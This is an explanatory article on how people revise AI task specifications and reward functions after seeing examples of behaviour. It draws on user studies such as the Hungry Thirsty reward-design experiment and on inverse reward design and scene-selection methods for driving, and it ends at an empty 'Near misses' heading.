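# Revising a task specification after seeing examples of model behaviour

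## What it means to revise a specification from examples

A specification is whatever a person gives an artificial intelligence (AI) system to tell it what to do. It may be a written instruction, a formal rule, a set of tests, a list of criteria or a reward function. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action, and a learning agent tries to maximise the total over time. Specifications often go wrong because people leave out what they take for granted or fail to foresee what their words and numbers imply. One remedy is to show the person examples of behaviour, such as a path that a robot would drive or an answer that a chatbot would give, so that they can correct the specification.

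*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses "specification" broadly enough to cover an agent's training environment and training algorithm. It describes misspecification as the gap between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what the designer implemented. (The terms come from a 2018 blog post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini.) Nobody has the ideal specification in writing, so it helps to talk about intended behaviour, meaning what the designer would accept on reflection, whether or not they have stated it. Reflection matters because a hasty verdict can be wrong and because people's standards can shift as they grade more outputs, an effect researchers call criteria drift.

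People often leave out mundane details. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) draws on two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes up an answer. It compares the first and last wordings of queries that users reworded after seeing an answer. The users had omitted the scope of the question, its terminology, and preferences such as format. Three people is a tiny sample, but the omissions are easy to recognise.

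When a prompt leaves out a requirement, a language model will often guess it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models often met requirements missing from the prompt, but inconsistently. Model updates were also more likely to degrade these guesses than behaviour the prompt had specified. An output that meets a requirement is therefore weak evidence that the specification includes it.

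### Allowed behaviour and intended behaviour

Let A be the set of behaviours that a specification allows, and I the set that the person would accept. For an agent that acts over time, each behaviour is a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. If the specification is a written rule, A contains the behaviours that comply with it. If it is a reward function, A contains the trajectories that earn the highest total reward, because a competent agent will pursue those.

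A specification is too permissive if it allows unwanted behaviour and too strict if it rules out acceptable behaviour. One instruction can have both faults. For example, "Book a direct flight" allows a departure at four in the morning and rules out a pleasant trip with one short stop.

A person can discover that a specification is too permissive by watching the system's behaviour. A system that follows its specification produces only behaviour in A, so an observer who dislikes what they see has found a member of A that lies outside I. They will not see the behaviour they want that lies outside A. There may be indirect hints that a rule is too strict, such as results that cost more than they should or a search that finds nothing, but to show that it is, somebody has to show the person a case that the rule excludes.

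People tend not to look for such cases. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argues that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias can be explained by a "positive test strategy", in which people tend to test cases they expect to fit their hypothesis. Someone checking the rule "no overnight stops" in this way looks at trips without overnight stops. Software has often encouraged this habit. *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) points out that model-finders, which search for situations that satisfy a formal specification, conventionally display one such situation at a time.

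### Why people misjudge what they have written

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives two reasons why somebody might write a faulty reward function in good faith. The person may hold wrong beliefs about the agent and what its actions do, or may be unable to work out how the agent will behave under a given reward. In the paper's example, an agent can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor mistakes each for the other. The supervisor picks a reward that makes the agent press the switch they think is safe, and the agent maximises that reward and ends up in the unsafe state.

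In their formal definition, the person has expectations about which states the agent should visit or avoid, and chooses a reward that would satisfy all of them if the agent worked as the person believes. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the real agent violates at least one expectation, meaning that some member of A lies outside I. The definition therefore covers rewards that are too permissive but not those that are merely too strict.

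Mechergui and Sreedharan also use the switches to prove that in some cases no reward function can both look right to the person and work for the agent. The example works only if the reward is for pressing a switch. A supervisor who could reward arrival in the safe state directly would have one reward that worked under either wiring. The conclusion is still useful. There may be no single "true" reward in the person's mind for a machine to recover, but expectations about outcomes carry over from the person's mistaken picture to the real situation. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm therefore asks about outcomes, with questions of the form "do I need to avoid this state?" On small grid worlds it needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average to find a plan that met every expectation. The answers came from a stored key rather than a human, and the algorithm needs a model of the person's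 mistaken beliefs before it starts.

People also misjudge the effects of instructions in plain language. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people each wrote a system prompt, the standing instruction that sets a chatbot's character, for a companion that would offer emotional support, and then predicted its traits. They misjudged 11 of 15 traits, expecting more empathy and honesty and less sycophancy than was measured. The measurements were scores computed from the internal activations of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers did not check these scores against what each chatbot wrote, so the size of the error is uncertain.

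About half of the participants also saw a chart of these scores before chatting. They wrote about as many versions of the prompt as the others (1.64 on average against 1.58) and ended up with similar chatbots, but trusted them more than the others did. A chart of trait scores differs from an interpretable example, which is a concrete piece of behaviour that a person can judge without reading the specification's formal text or the model's internals.

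### How well non-experts write and predict objectives

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, measured how well people write a specification and how well they foresee its effects. Most of the 30 main participants had never taken an AI course, but experts also write faulty rewards. Fifteen people watched videos of three tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to charge its battery and deliver a passenger. For each video they wrote a goal, which listed facts that should hold at the end, and a reward, which assigned points for taking a given action while a given fact held, for a total of 45 goals and 45 rewards. The researchers compared each goal with the correct list and computed what an agent would do under each reward.

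Only 17.8% of the goals were correct, compared with 46.7% of the rewards, which was the reverse of what the researchers had expected. The most common mistake in goals was to include a fact that was true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts the suitcase down before the end. No plan can then satisfy every fact in the goal. Participants still preferred goals, and 87% found them easier to write. Rewards took about 1.8 times as long to write.

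The scoring was somewhat more lenient for rewards than for goals. Four of the 21 rewards counted as correct also allowed behaviour other than what the video showed, which Rani and colleagues call underspecification, while a goal that left something out counted as wrong. Without those four, 38% of the rewards were correct, still about double the figure for goals. Most of the correct answers of both kinds were "overspecified", meaning that a smaller specification would have had the same effect. This is different from being too strict, because an overspecified objective still produces the behaviour in the video.

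In a follow-up, five new people saw the same tasks with animations that marked each fact as it stopped being true. This time, 73.3% of goals and 66.7% of rewards were correct. This is weak evidence, since the five people wrote only 15 specifications of each kind, but it suggests that what a display draws attention to can matter as much as the behaviour it shows. In another variant, 15 people did only the suitcase task and gave points for facts but not actions; 66.7% of goals and 66.7% of rewards were correct.

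A separate group of 15 received correct specifications and picked, from three videos, the one that matched. They chose correctly for 93.3% of goals and 91.1% of rewards, where guessing would give 33%. These results fit, but don't establish, roughly the assumption behind showing examples, which is that people recognise the consequences of a specification far better than they can write one. Picking one video of three is easier than filling in a blank table, and these participants read correct specifications, whereas a person revising their own has a faulty one. The tasks were also small, with six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness, and nobody could see what their own specification produced and try again.

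### The revision loop

An invented case shows how trying again works. A traveller tells a booking assistant to "book the cheapest flight" from Dublin to Athens.

Each round of revision starts with choosing an example, and typical examples may reveal nothing wrong with the specification. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) built a tool for revising language model prompts and tested it on content moderation, with simulated users who followed fixed policies. Of the comments the tool generated to be hard or ambiguous under the particular prompt being revised, 64% exposed a fault in that prompt, compared with 3% of the typical comments generated by a model.

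Suppose the assistant shows the traveller a 39-hour trip with two overnight stops, and the traveller rejects it. The rejection rules out that trip but doesn't show why. The traveller may object to staying overnight, to the number of stops or to the total time. Or the instruction may be fine and the assistant may have misread a timetable, in which case rewriting the instruction would be a mistake.

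The reviser then turns the case into a rule. "No overnight stops", "at most one stop" and "under 12 hours" all fix the example, but they give different results on later trips.

| Trip | No overnight stops | At most one stop | Under 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two overnight stops, 39 hours | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Two daytime stops, 10 hours | allowed | excluded | allowed |
| One daytime stop, 14 hours | allowed | allowed | excluded |
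| One overnight stop, 19 hours | excluded | allowed | excluded |

A distinguishing example is one that is acceptable under one candidate reading of the specification but not under another. Here two such trips are enough to separate the three rules. If the traveller accepts both the 10-hour and the 14-hour trip, only "no overnight stops" fits. If the traveller accepts just the 14-hour trip, only "at most one stop" fits, and if just the 10-hour trip, only "under 12 hours". If the traveller rejects both, none of the three rules is sufficient alone. The traveller might also accept the trip in the last row, perhaps because they have a sister in Rome and would happily spend a night there. Under "no overnight stops" the assistant will never offer that trip, so the traveller may never learn that the rule is too strict.

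In the study behind *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026), people wrote access rules and then revised them after reading vignettes, short scenarios that tested the rules. One participant changed "guests" to "friends" and then to "explicitly listed/approved friends" after a vignette about a friend of a friend. Another replaced "12 hours" with 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays because a vignette had exposed the missing start time. A third settled for "parents *detected* in the same room" instead of "parents in the same room", since no system could verify that the parents were there. That last change makes the rule enforceable by replacing the condition the person wanted with one a sensor can report, but the sensor's report may not match who is in the room.

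Finally, someone has to check the new rule on held-out cases, which are cases that weren't used in the revision. The example that prompted the rule can't serve as a test, because the rule is bound to fit it. Lee and Kahng's tool does some checking during revision. When users mark an output as wrong, they write or pick a reason, and the tool generates three similar inputs to check whether the reason applies to them too. It then proposes a revised prompt and reruns every case the user has collected so far, which guards against breaking what already worked. To measure success, Lee and Kahng used a separate set of real comments.

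### Ways of changing the specification

A revision is any change to the specification that an example prompts, such as a traveller adding "no overnight stops" to a request. One new phrase can clarify what the model should do in thousands of future cases, but it can also make the model fail in some cases it handled well before.

A person can instead leave the wording alone and record the verdict as a constraint, such as "never this trip" or "always this output for this input". Such a constraint is hard to misread but covers only one case. Lee and Kahng's simulation suggests how much is lost when a revision stays close to one case. A single round raised accuracy on held-out comments from 0.403 to 0.428 without the written reason and the neighbouring cases, and to 0.502 with both. Piling up instructions can also make models perform worse, as *What Prompts Don't Say* found when it put every requirement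 into one prompt.

The person can also choose among candidate versions that a system or another person has prepared, as in the table. This requires the least work from the person, sometimes just a couple of verdicts. It works only if at least one candidate is good, and a procedure that always returns the best remaining candidate will not reveal when all of them are bad.

### What would count as evidence

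People's satisfaction with a revised specification is poor evidence that it has improved. In Karny and colleagues' study, participants trusted their chatbots more after seeing the chart, but they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

The cleanest test of a revision uses a known right answer. Rani and colleagues had one in each video, and Lee and Kahng had one in their simulated moderators. The moderators' prompts rose in accuracy from 0.41 to about 0.59 over eight rounds, then levelled off. Such tests are less realistic, because people with specification problems can't write down their intention in full. Independent tests are closer to practice. For *What Prompts Don't Say*, researchers wrote an automatic check for each of the 60 requirements and had people validate it, so judging the result didn't depend on the prompt's author.

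When an intention exists only in someone's head, a revised specification can only be checked against that person's later judgement. Lee and Kahng gave 16 people up to ten minutes with their tool and up to ten with a plain prompt editor, on different moderation tasks. After each session, participants labelled 20 held-out posts, and the researchers measured how well the revised prompt matched those labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a filter flags acceptable posts or misses bad ones. Prompts revised with the tool scored 0.69, and those revised with the plain editor scored 0.56. Because participants labelled the posts after the session, the examples may have changed what they wanted as well as what they wrote. The tool also suggested wording, which the plain editor did not, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the examples alone.

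Any claim that examples help people revise a specification needs a comparison with the same effort spent without examples, because people can discover what they left out in other ways. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 spreadsheet users do one task with an agent that acted at once and another with an agent that first asked clarifying questions and drew up a plan. With the first agent, 35% of the users' new requirements emerged only after they had seen its edits, compared with 10% with the second. But the total number of new requirements was nearly the same (6.4 and 6.5 per task), and the finished workbooks had similar features. Tasks took somewhat longer with the planning agent, at 10.4 minutes on average against 8.8. Counting only the requirements people added after seeing behaviour would therefore have overstated what the examples contributed,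 because a few questions could also have drawn out many of those requirements.

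## Reinforcement-learning experts who tuned rewards by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring reward. Many designers write a reward function, train an agent on it, look at whatever behaviour results and edit the reward. Their results are a useful comparison for methods that choose which examples to look at. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners about the last reward function they had designed. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, and 18 had judged it by watching the agent after training. The researchers then gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward by trial and error for a small task. More than half submitted a reward that failed to encode the task.

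### The Hungry Thirsty task

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small square grid. Food sits in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves between squares. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move one square, eat or drink. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. Drinking at the water removes thirst, but on each later step there is a 10% chance that thirst returns. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, so a good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

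Participants wrote their reward as four numbers, [a, b, c, d], and the agent received one of them at every step, depending on its state.

| Number | State of the agent | Value that matches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| a | hungry and thirsty | 0 |
| b | hungry, not thirsty | 0 |
| c | not hungry, thirsty | 1 |
| d | neither | 1 |

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] counts the steps without hunger, so it matches the goal exactly, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants "shaped" their reward, adding points or penalties along the way to make learning faster, such as points for not being thirsty. Many algorithms do learn this task faster from a shaped reward, but shaping can also change which behaviour earns the most.

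The participants were "experts" in a slightly loose sense, since a single in-depth course was enough to qualify. They were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Each received $40 and had to train at least three agents, choosing the learning algorithm and its settings as well as the reward. The ten whose choices produced the most steps without hunger earned another $10. The first 12 people worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

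### What participants could see

While an agent trained, the participant's screen showed three charts: the number of steps without hunger in each episode, the total reward in each episode, and a heat map of where the agent spent its time. Afterwards, the participant could watch the trained agent play one episode and go back to the charts and settings of earlier attempts.

Participants had interpretable examples. They also had a running score on the true goal, which designers rarely get. An agent that spent the whole episode at the water would have scored about zero on the first chart. But participants didn't have to watch any episodes, and they didn't choose the map. Food and water moved to random corners each time a participant trained a new agent and stayed there throughout that agent's training.

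### What they submitted

Booth and colleagues checked each final reward by calculating the best policy for it, using the participant's own discount factor (a setting that makes later rewards count for less). If that policy spent as many steps without hunger as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1], the reward was valid on that map. No agent had to learn the policy, so poor learning couldn't make a good reward fail the check.

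Participants had tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 (83%) were valid with food and water at adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid with them at opposite corners. A reward has to be valid on every map to encode the task, so the other 16 (53%) did not encode it. Results were worse on the larger grid, where 4 of 12 rewards were valid with food and water at opposite corners, compared with 10 of 18 on the smaller grid.

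### A reward that works only when the food is near

Participant P23 submitted the reward [-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. On the 4 × 4 grid, food and water are between 3 and 9 steps apart. The best policy under this reward goes to eat when the food is 3 steps away but stays at the water when the food is 9 steps away.

A rough calculation explains the difference. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.5 on most steps and -0.05 on the occasional step when it is thirsty, or about 0.45 a step. At the food it earns 1 a step until thirst returns, which takes ten steps on average (it earns only 0.5 on the last). One visit to the food therefore yields about 5 points more than ten steps at the water.

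But the agent may get thirsty on the way and have to turn back without eating. Its chance of arriving in time is 0.9³, or about 0.73, when the food is near and 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, when it is far. It also eventually has to walk back thirsty, which earns it about 0.5 less reward per step than staying put.

| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving before thirst returns | 0.73 | 0.39 |
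| Expected gain from eating | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Expected number of thirsty steps | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Cost of those steps | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Approximate net gain from the trip | 2.1 | -1.5 |

These figures are approximate because they ignore the discount factor and the end of the episode. On the same assumptions, the trip stops being worthwhile when the food is about six steps away. If P23 had set b to 0, waiting at the water would have earned roughly 0 points, while a trip to the far corner would still have earned about 3.

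P23 could easily have missed this. There are 12 ways to place food and water in different corners, and only four put them at opposite corners. If all 12 are equally likely, someone who trains one agent has a two-in-three chance of not seeing opposite corners, and someone who trains four has about a 20% chance. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), He and Dragan proposed searching for environments where a reward fails and showing them to the designer. Booth and colleagues also see the result as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a full statement of it.

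### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Besides bad luck with maps, the way participants chose rewards could also lead to mistakes. Thinking aloud while choosing the numbers, 83% of participants described ranking the four states from best to worst. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, that being both was worst and should get -1, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. P25 settled on [-1.0, 0.3, -0.35, 1.0], for which the best policy is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely.

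People who rank states treat each reward as a grade for the state, but the agent collects that reward on every step it spends there. A fairly good state that the agent can stay in all episode may therefore earn more in total than an excellent one it reaches only after a long walk. P23's rewards rank the states sensibly, with both needs unmet lowest and both met highest, but they still produce the wrong behaviour on the far map. Booth and colleagues consider this neglect of accumulated reward the main cause of invalid rewards. Only 30% of participants said anything to suggest that they had thought about how rewards accumulate.

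Oddly, P23 was one of them. P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23 submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state. Perhaps the problem seemed to be gone after a run or two on easy maps, or perhaps P23 ran out of time.

Even a designer who sees the agent loitering at the water may draw the wrong conclusion. A natural response is to penalise being both hungry and thirsty more heavily, but this gives the agent more reason to stay at the water, because it is in that state whenever it walks back from the food thirsty. The designer may also blame the algorithm, its settings or too little training, all of which participants could change between runs. In the survey, 13 of the 24 practitioners said they had changed the reward after seeing performance level off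 too low, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings (some had done both). Rani and colleagues' participants were good at picking the video that matched a correct reward, but finding the reward value that caused bad behaviour in a video is harder.

About half of the participants pointed out an error at least once before changing their reward. Others were largely guessing. Participant P28 ranked the states, then decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" for the last number.

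### Rewards that suit only one learning algorithm

A reward can encode the task correctly and still be hard for an agent to learn from, or easy for one algorithm and hopeless for another. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it does better than some alternative under particular learning conditions but worse than that alternative across a wider range of conditions. The conditions include the algorithm, its settings and the task. If M(r, D) is the average score of agents that learn from reward r under conditions D, then r₁ is overfit to the conditions D₁ when there is another reward r₂ such that

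M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D),

where D is the wider range.

To find out how common this is, the researchers trained agents on each of 5,196 rewards for the 6 × 6 grid, using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. They ranked the rewards by the number of steps without hunger during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. The two rankings were only weakly correlated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. For example, the reward [-1, -1, -1, 0.1] averaged about 12,600 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,300 with 0.8.

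Some of that difference may be unrelated to learning, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. The learning rate is a clearer test, since it only controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates. The correlation for the learning rate was 0.11.

Switching algorithms had a similar effect. The researchers tested 107 rewards that participants had written, using Q-learning and three algorithms based on neural networks (DDQN, A2C and PPO), and found correlations ranging from -0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, the reward [-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] led to 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When they repeated that test 30 times, the gap narrowed to roughly 139,000 steps versus 15,000, as one would expect after picking out the most extreme result, but remained very large.

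Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting in what participants chose to submit. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid on at least the easy maps, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that clearly beat their final one on at least one of the three neural-network algorithms. P20, for example, dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted [-5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The submitted reward is [-0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1] multiplied by 100. This scaling can't change which behaviour is best, but it may well have disrupted the learning.

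The 68% figure probably overstates bad judgement. A participant counted as having overfit if an earlier reward beat their final one on any of three algorithms, even one they had never used, although their bonus depended on how well the reward worked with their own algorithm. When the researchers averaged over all three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had passed over a clearly better reward.

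Overfitting also makes examples harder to interpret. A competent agent's behaviour shows what its reward favours, but an agent in training may not be competent yet. If it wanders aimlessly, the reward may be fine and the algorithm may have failed to learn from it. A designer who changes the reward in response may end up with one that suits only that algorithm.

### How far the results reach

Booth and colleagues studied one small task in which the designer could write the true goal in four numbers and did not need to shape the reward. In other tasks, a reward for the goal alone is often too hard to learn from. A robot that gets a point only for finishing a job may never finish it by chance, so its designer has to add intermediate rewards and has more chances to make mistakes.

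The study also had no comparison group. Every participant got random maps, so there is no way to tell how many of the 16 faulty rewards a well-chosen map would have exposed, or how many participants would then have made the right change.

### Giving designers a score as well as clips

Two later experiments did have comparison conditions, though neither repeated the original study. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) reused the 4 × 4 version of Hungry Thirsty and rewards from Booth and colleagues' data. Eleven practitioners chose the better of two rewards, and could consult video clips of 12 trajectories ranked from best to worst. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and over half of them did no better than chance. The choices were difficult because the researchers had favoured pairs that differed in scale or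 that graded states by their immediate value.

The same participants also made choices using an "alignment score". For each pair of trajectories, the software checked whether the reward put them in the same order as the ranking. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If five of six pairs are in the same order, the score is (5 - 1)/6, or about 0.67. Participants chose correctly 93% of the time with this score, and 95% of the time when they also had a chart of the two rankings.

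In the second experiment, practitioners had to write the reward themselves. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 of them to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. Participants watched pairs of landings in which somebody else had marked the better one, and tried to find weights that fitted those preferences. Everyone could rewatch the clips and see the total reward their current weights gave each landing, and six people also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on these six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The size of the difference is very uncertain because the groups were so small (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). Participants still needed many attempts, changing their weights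 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

Participants in both experiments had the same clips with and without the score, so the clips can't account for the improvement. People seem to have needed help working out what their reward implied about the clips. The score also avoids the trouble with learning algorithms, because it applies the reward to existing trajectories without training an agent. But it can only reveal faults that show up in those trajectories. P23's reward might have scored very well on clips in which the food was always near.

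Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose inferring reward weights from the designer's preferences instead of having the designer set them. The designer first lists what matters in the task and how to measure it. The system then shows the designer two hypothetical trajectories at a time, and each choice of the better one rules out some of the possible weights. Comparing whole trajectories removes the temptation to grade single states. The system selects each pair so that some weights remain possible whichever trajectory the designer chooses, which keeps the choices consistent with one another. The drawback is that a careless choice can permanently rule out the right weights, and no later choice will contradict it. Shi and Knox haven't yet tested the method with people.

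### When language models do the tuning

Language models can now write a reward, train an agent with it and Revise the reward repeatedly, without leaving any of these steps to a person. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems on simulated robots. Later rounds of revision improved results less and less, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights in a reward and seldom changed its structure.

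High scores didn't guarantee sensible behaviour either. Two of the researchers rated video clips for whether the robot had done the task and whether it had done so naturally. On humanoid tasks that included walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The benchmark's reward was partly at fault, since simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well.

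The raters' judgements of whether a task was complete correlated fairly well with the benchmark's score for robot arms handling objects (0.78), but poorly for robots assisting a patient (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). There were only two raters, but some of what they missed can't be seen on video. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The researchers therefore recommend that a model judging the clips also get measurements such as speed wherever the task depends on them.

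## Driving scenes chosen to make a designer's reward fail

He and Dragan's *Assisted Robust Reward Design* describes software that proposes a driving scene to expose mistakes like the one P23 made, which showed only when food and water were far apart. The designer sees how the car drives in that scene under the current reward, then revises the reward. The method builds on inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Inverse Reward Design*.

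### A written reward as evidence

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and dirt over grass. She doesn't think of lava, so if there is lava between the robot and the gold, a robot that follows her reward literally will drive straight into it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants only in the kind of place she had in mind when she wrote it. On a lawn with dirt paths, a reward that heavily penalises lava leads to the same route as one that ignores it. Alice would have had no reason to prefer either, so choosing the one that ignores lava is not evidence that she is happy for the robot to cross it.

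To make this precise, they assume that there is a true reward, which Alice can't write down, and that she writes a proxy reward that works fairly well in the environment she is considering:

P(proxy | true reward, environment) ∝ exp(β × S)

S is the score that the true reward gives to the behaviour the proxy produces in that environment, and β is the designer's reliability. If β is 0, she picks a proxy at random, and if it is very large, she nearly always picks one of the best. With β = 1, a proxy whose behaviour scores two points higher is about 7.4 times as likely to be picked (e² ≈ 7.4). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy that Alice wrote. Rewards that differ only in how they treat lava keep the same relative odds as before, because the lawn has no lava.

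A robot can act on this uncertainty by choosing the route that does best under the worst of the plausible rewards. In simulations, such a robot reliably avoided lava when it had a feature that identified lava, and did less well when it had to rely on a terrain classifier trained without examples of lava. But the same caution would make it avoid unexpectedly good things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key.

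In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to compare reward functions chosen to be informative, whereas He and Dragan choose scenes.

### How the software picks a scene

In He and Dragan's task, a simulated car has to merge into the leftmost lane of a three-lane highway, among two other cars and two traffic cones. Its reward is a weighted sum of six features: speed, control effort, position relative to the target lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles, and leaving the road. The designer sets the weights. Scenes differ in where the cones are and where the other cars start. There are about 274,000 possible scenes, too many for anyone to check.

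The observation model is the same as for Alice, except that S is now the total true score over all the scenes the designer has worked on.

1. The software draws 500 candidate rewards to represent what the designer might want. At first it treats all weights as equally likely.
2. The designer writes a reward that works in the scenes shown so far.
3. The software asks, for each candidate, how likely the designer would have been to write this reward if that candidate were the true one. It reweights the candidates accordingly and draws a new set of 500, in which likely candidates appear more often.
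4. It picks 64 possible scenes at random and works out how the car would drive in each of them under each candidate, which makes 32,000 drives.
5. It estimates how much the designer's next reward would reduce its uncertainty in each scene, and shows the designer the scene with the largest expected reduction.
6. The designer revises the reward, and the software returns to step 3.

The reduction in step 5 is the information gain. If H is the uncertainty about the true reward, measured in bits, then

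information gain = H(now) - expected H(after the designer's next reward).

Suppose only two candidate rewards are left, one cautious and one hasty, and they are equally likely. The uncertainty is then 1 bit, as for a coin toss. The scenes below are invented.

| Scene | Cautious reward | Hasty reward | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | merges at once | merges at once | 0 bits |
| Cars and cones close on every side | stays in lane | stays in lane | 0 bits |
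| One car in the left lane, narrow gap in front of it | waits | squeezes in without touching | up to 1 bit |
| Cone too close to avoid | hits the cone | hits the cone | 0 bits |

In the third scene, a designer who never made mistakes would always choose the right reward and provide the full bit of information. A fallible designer provides less; if the better drive scores two points more than the other, β is 1, and the designer chooses between only these two rewards, they will choose the right one 88% of the time, and the information gain is about 0.47 bits.

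The designer's response to the crowded scene in the second row would reveal nothing, even though that scene looks like a tougher test than the third. Information gain depends on disagreement between candidate rewards, and He and Dragan don't tell the software to look for failures. It finds them anyway, because when plausible rewards disagree about a scene, the current reward must be wrong under some of them. The failures can be of either kind. If the current reward is the cautious one, the designer may see a car in the third scene wait behind a gap it could safely have used.

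He and Dragan simplified the computation by having the software look only one round ahead and estimate the gain as if the designer's next reward would be exactly right. Each proposal still took about four minutes to compute.

### Results with simulated designers

He and Dragan first replaced the designer with a program that had a known true reward and made random errors. Over nine rounds of revision, they compared their method with picking scenes at random and with picking the most difficult scenes, those in which cars and cones started closest to the designer's car. They tested the results on 500 scenes from a separate set with traffic arranged somewhat differently, and measured how far the car's drive fell short of the best possible one.

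The scenes with the highest information gain led to better driving than random or difficult scenes (p < 0.05). This held both when the simulated designer had to write one reward for all the scenes so far and when it could write one for the newest scene alone. The sizes of the differences appear only in He and Dragan's plots. These scenes also exposed larger faults in the current reward than those chosen by the other methods. In one of them, the car crashed on a fairly empty road, with only two other vehicles present. The difficulty measure would have rated this scene too easy to select.

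The simulation favoured the method in one respect, because the simulated designer's errors followed the same formula that the software used to interpret them. Human errors may be more systematic. For example, Booth and colleagues' participant P25 wrote a reward that kept the agent standing at the water, and software using this formula would have inferred that P25 wanted the agent to stand there. In He and Dragan's procedure, designers can at least see what their reward does and change it before the next round.

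The software can drive the car with the average of its candidate rewards, and this average outperformed the reward the simulated designer wrote. So part of the improvement came from how the software interpreted the designer's revisions, and a designer who used only their own final reward would have missed that part.

### Fourteen robotics experts

He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts had ten minutes to get to know the features before they began designing rewards for the way they would like the car to drive. They worked through four rounds with each of the three methods for choosing scenes, and the researchers varied the order of the methods. With three random seeds, this made 36 reward designs. (The paper doesn't make clear whether that is the number per expert or the overall total.)

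Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan checked the resulting drives for seven kinds of violation:

- driving too fast
- driving too slowly or backing up
- steering or accelerating too hard
- hitting another car
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane while merging

The experts' rewards didn't include these checks. In test scenes, the rewards designed with the information-gain scenes caused the fewest violations on average. As with the simulations, the averages appear only in a plot, and the text reports no significance test for them.

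This is better evidence about the choice of examples than Booth and colleagues could offer, because everyone revised for the same number of rounds with each method and only the scenes differed. The violation count is a crude measure, though, and a lower count needn't mean fewer crashes. Each drive lasts ten time steps, and the count goes up by one for every rule broken at every step. A car that speeds throughout adds ten, while a car that clips a cone for one step adds one.

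The experts also watched the car drive in each new scene under their latest reward and rated its behaviour. By these ratings, the information-gain scenes revealed edge cases better than the difficult scenes did. The difficult scenes tended to be repetitive, and the car often handled them well, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with the same problem.

### Near misses

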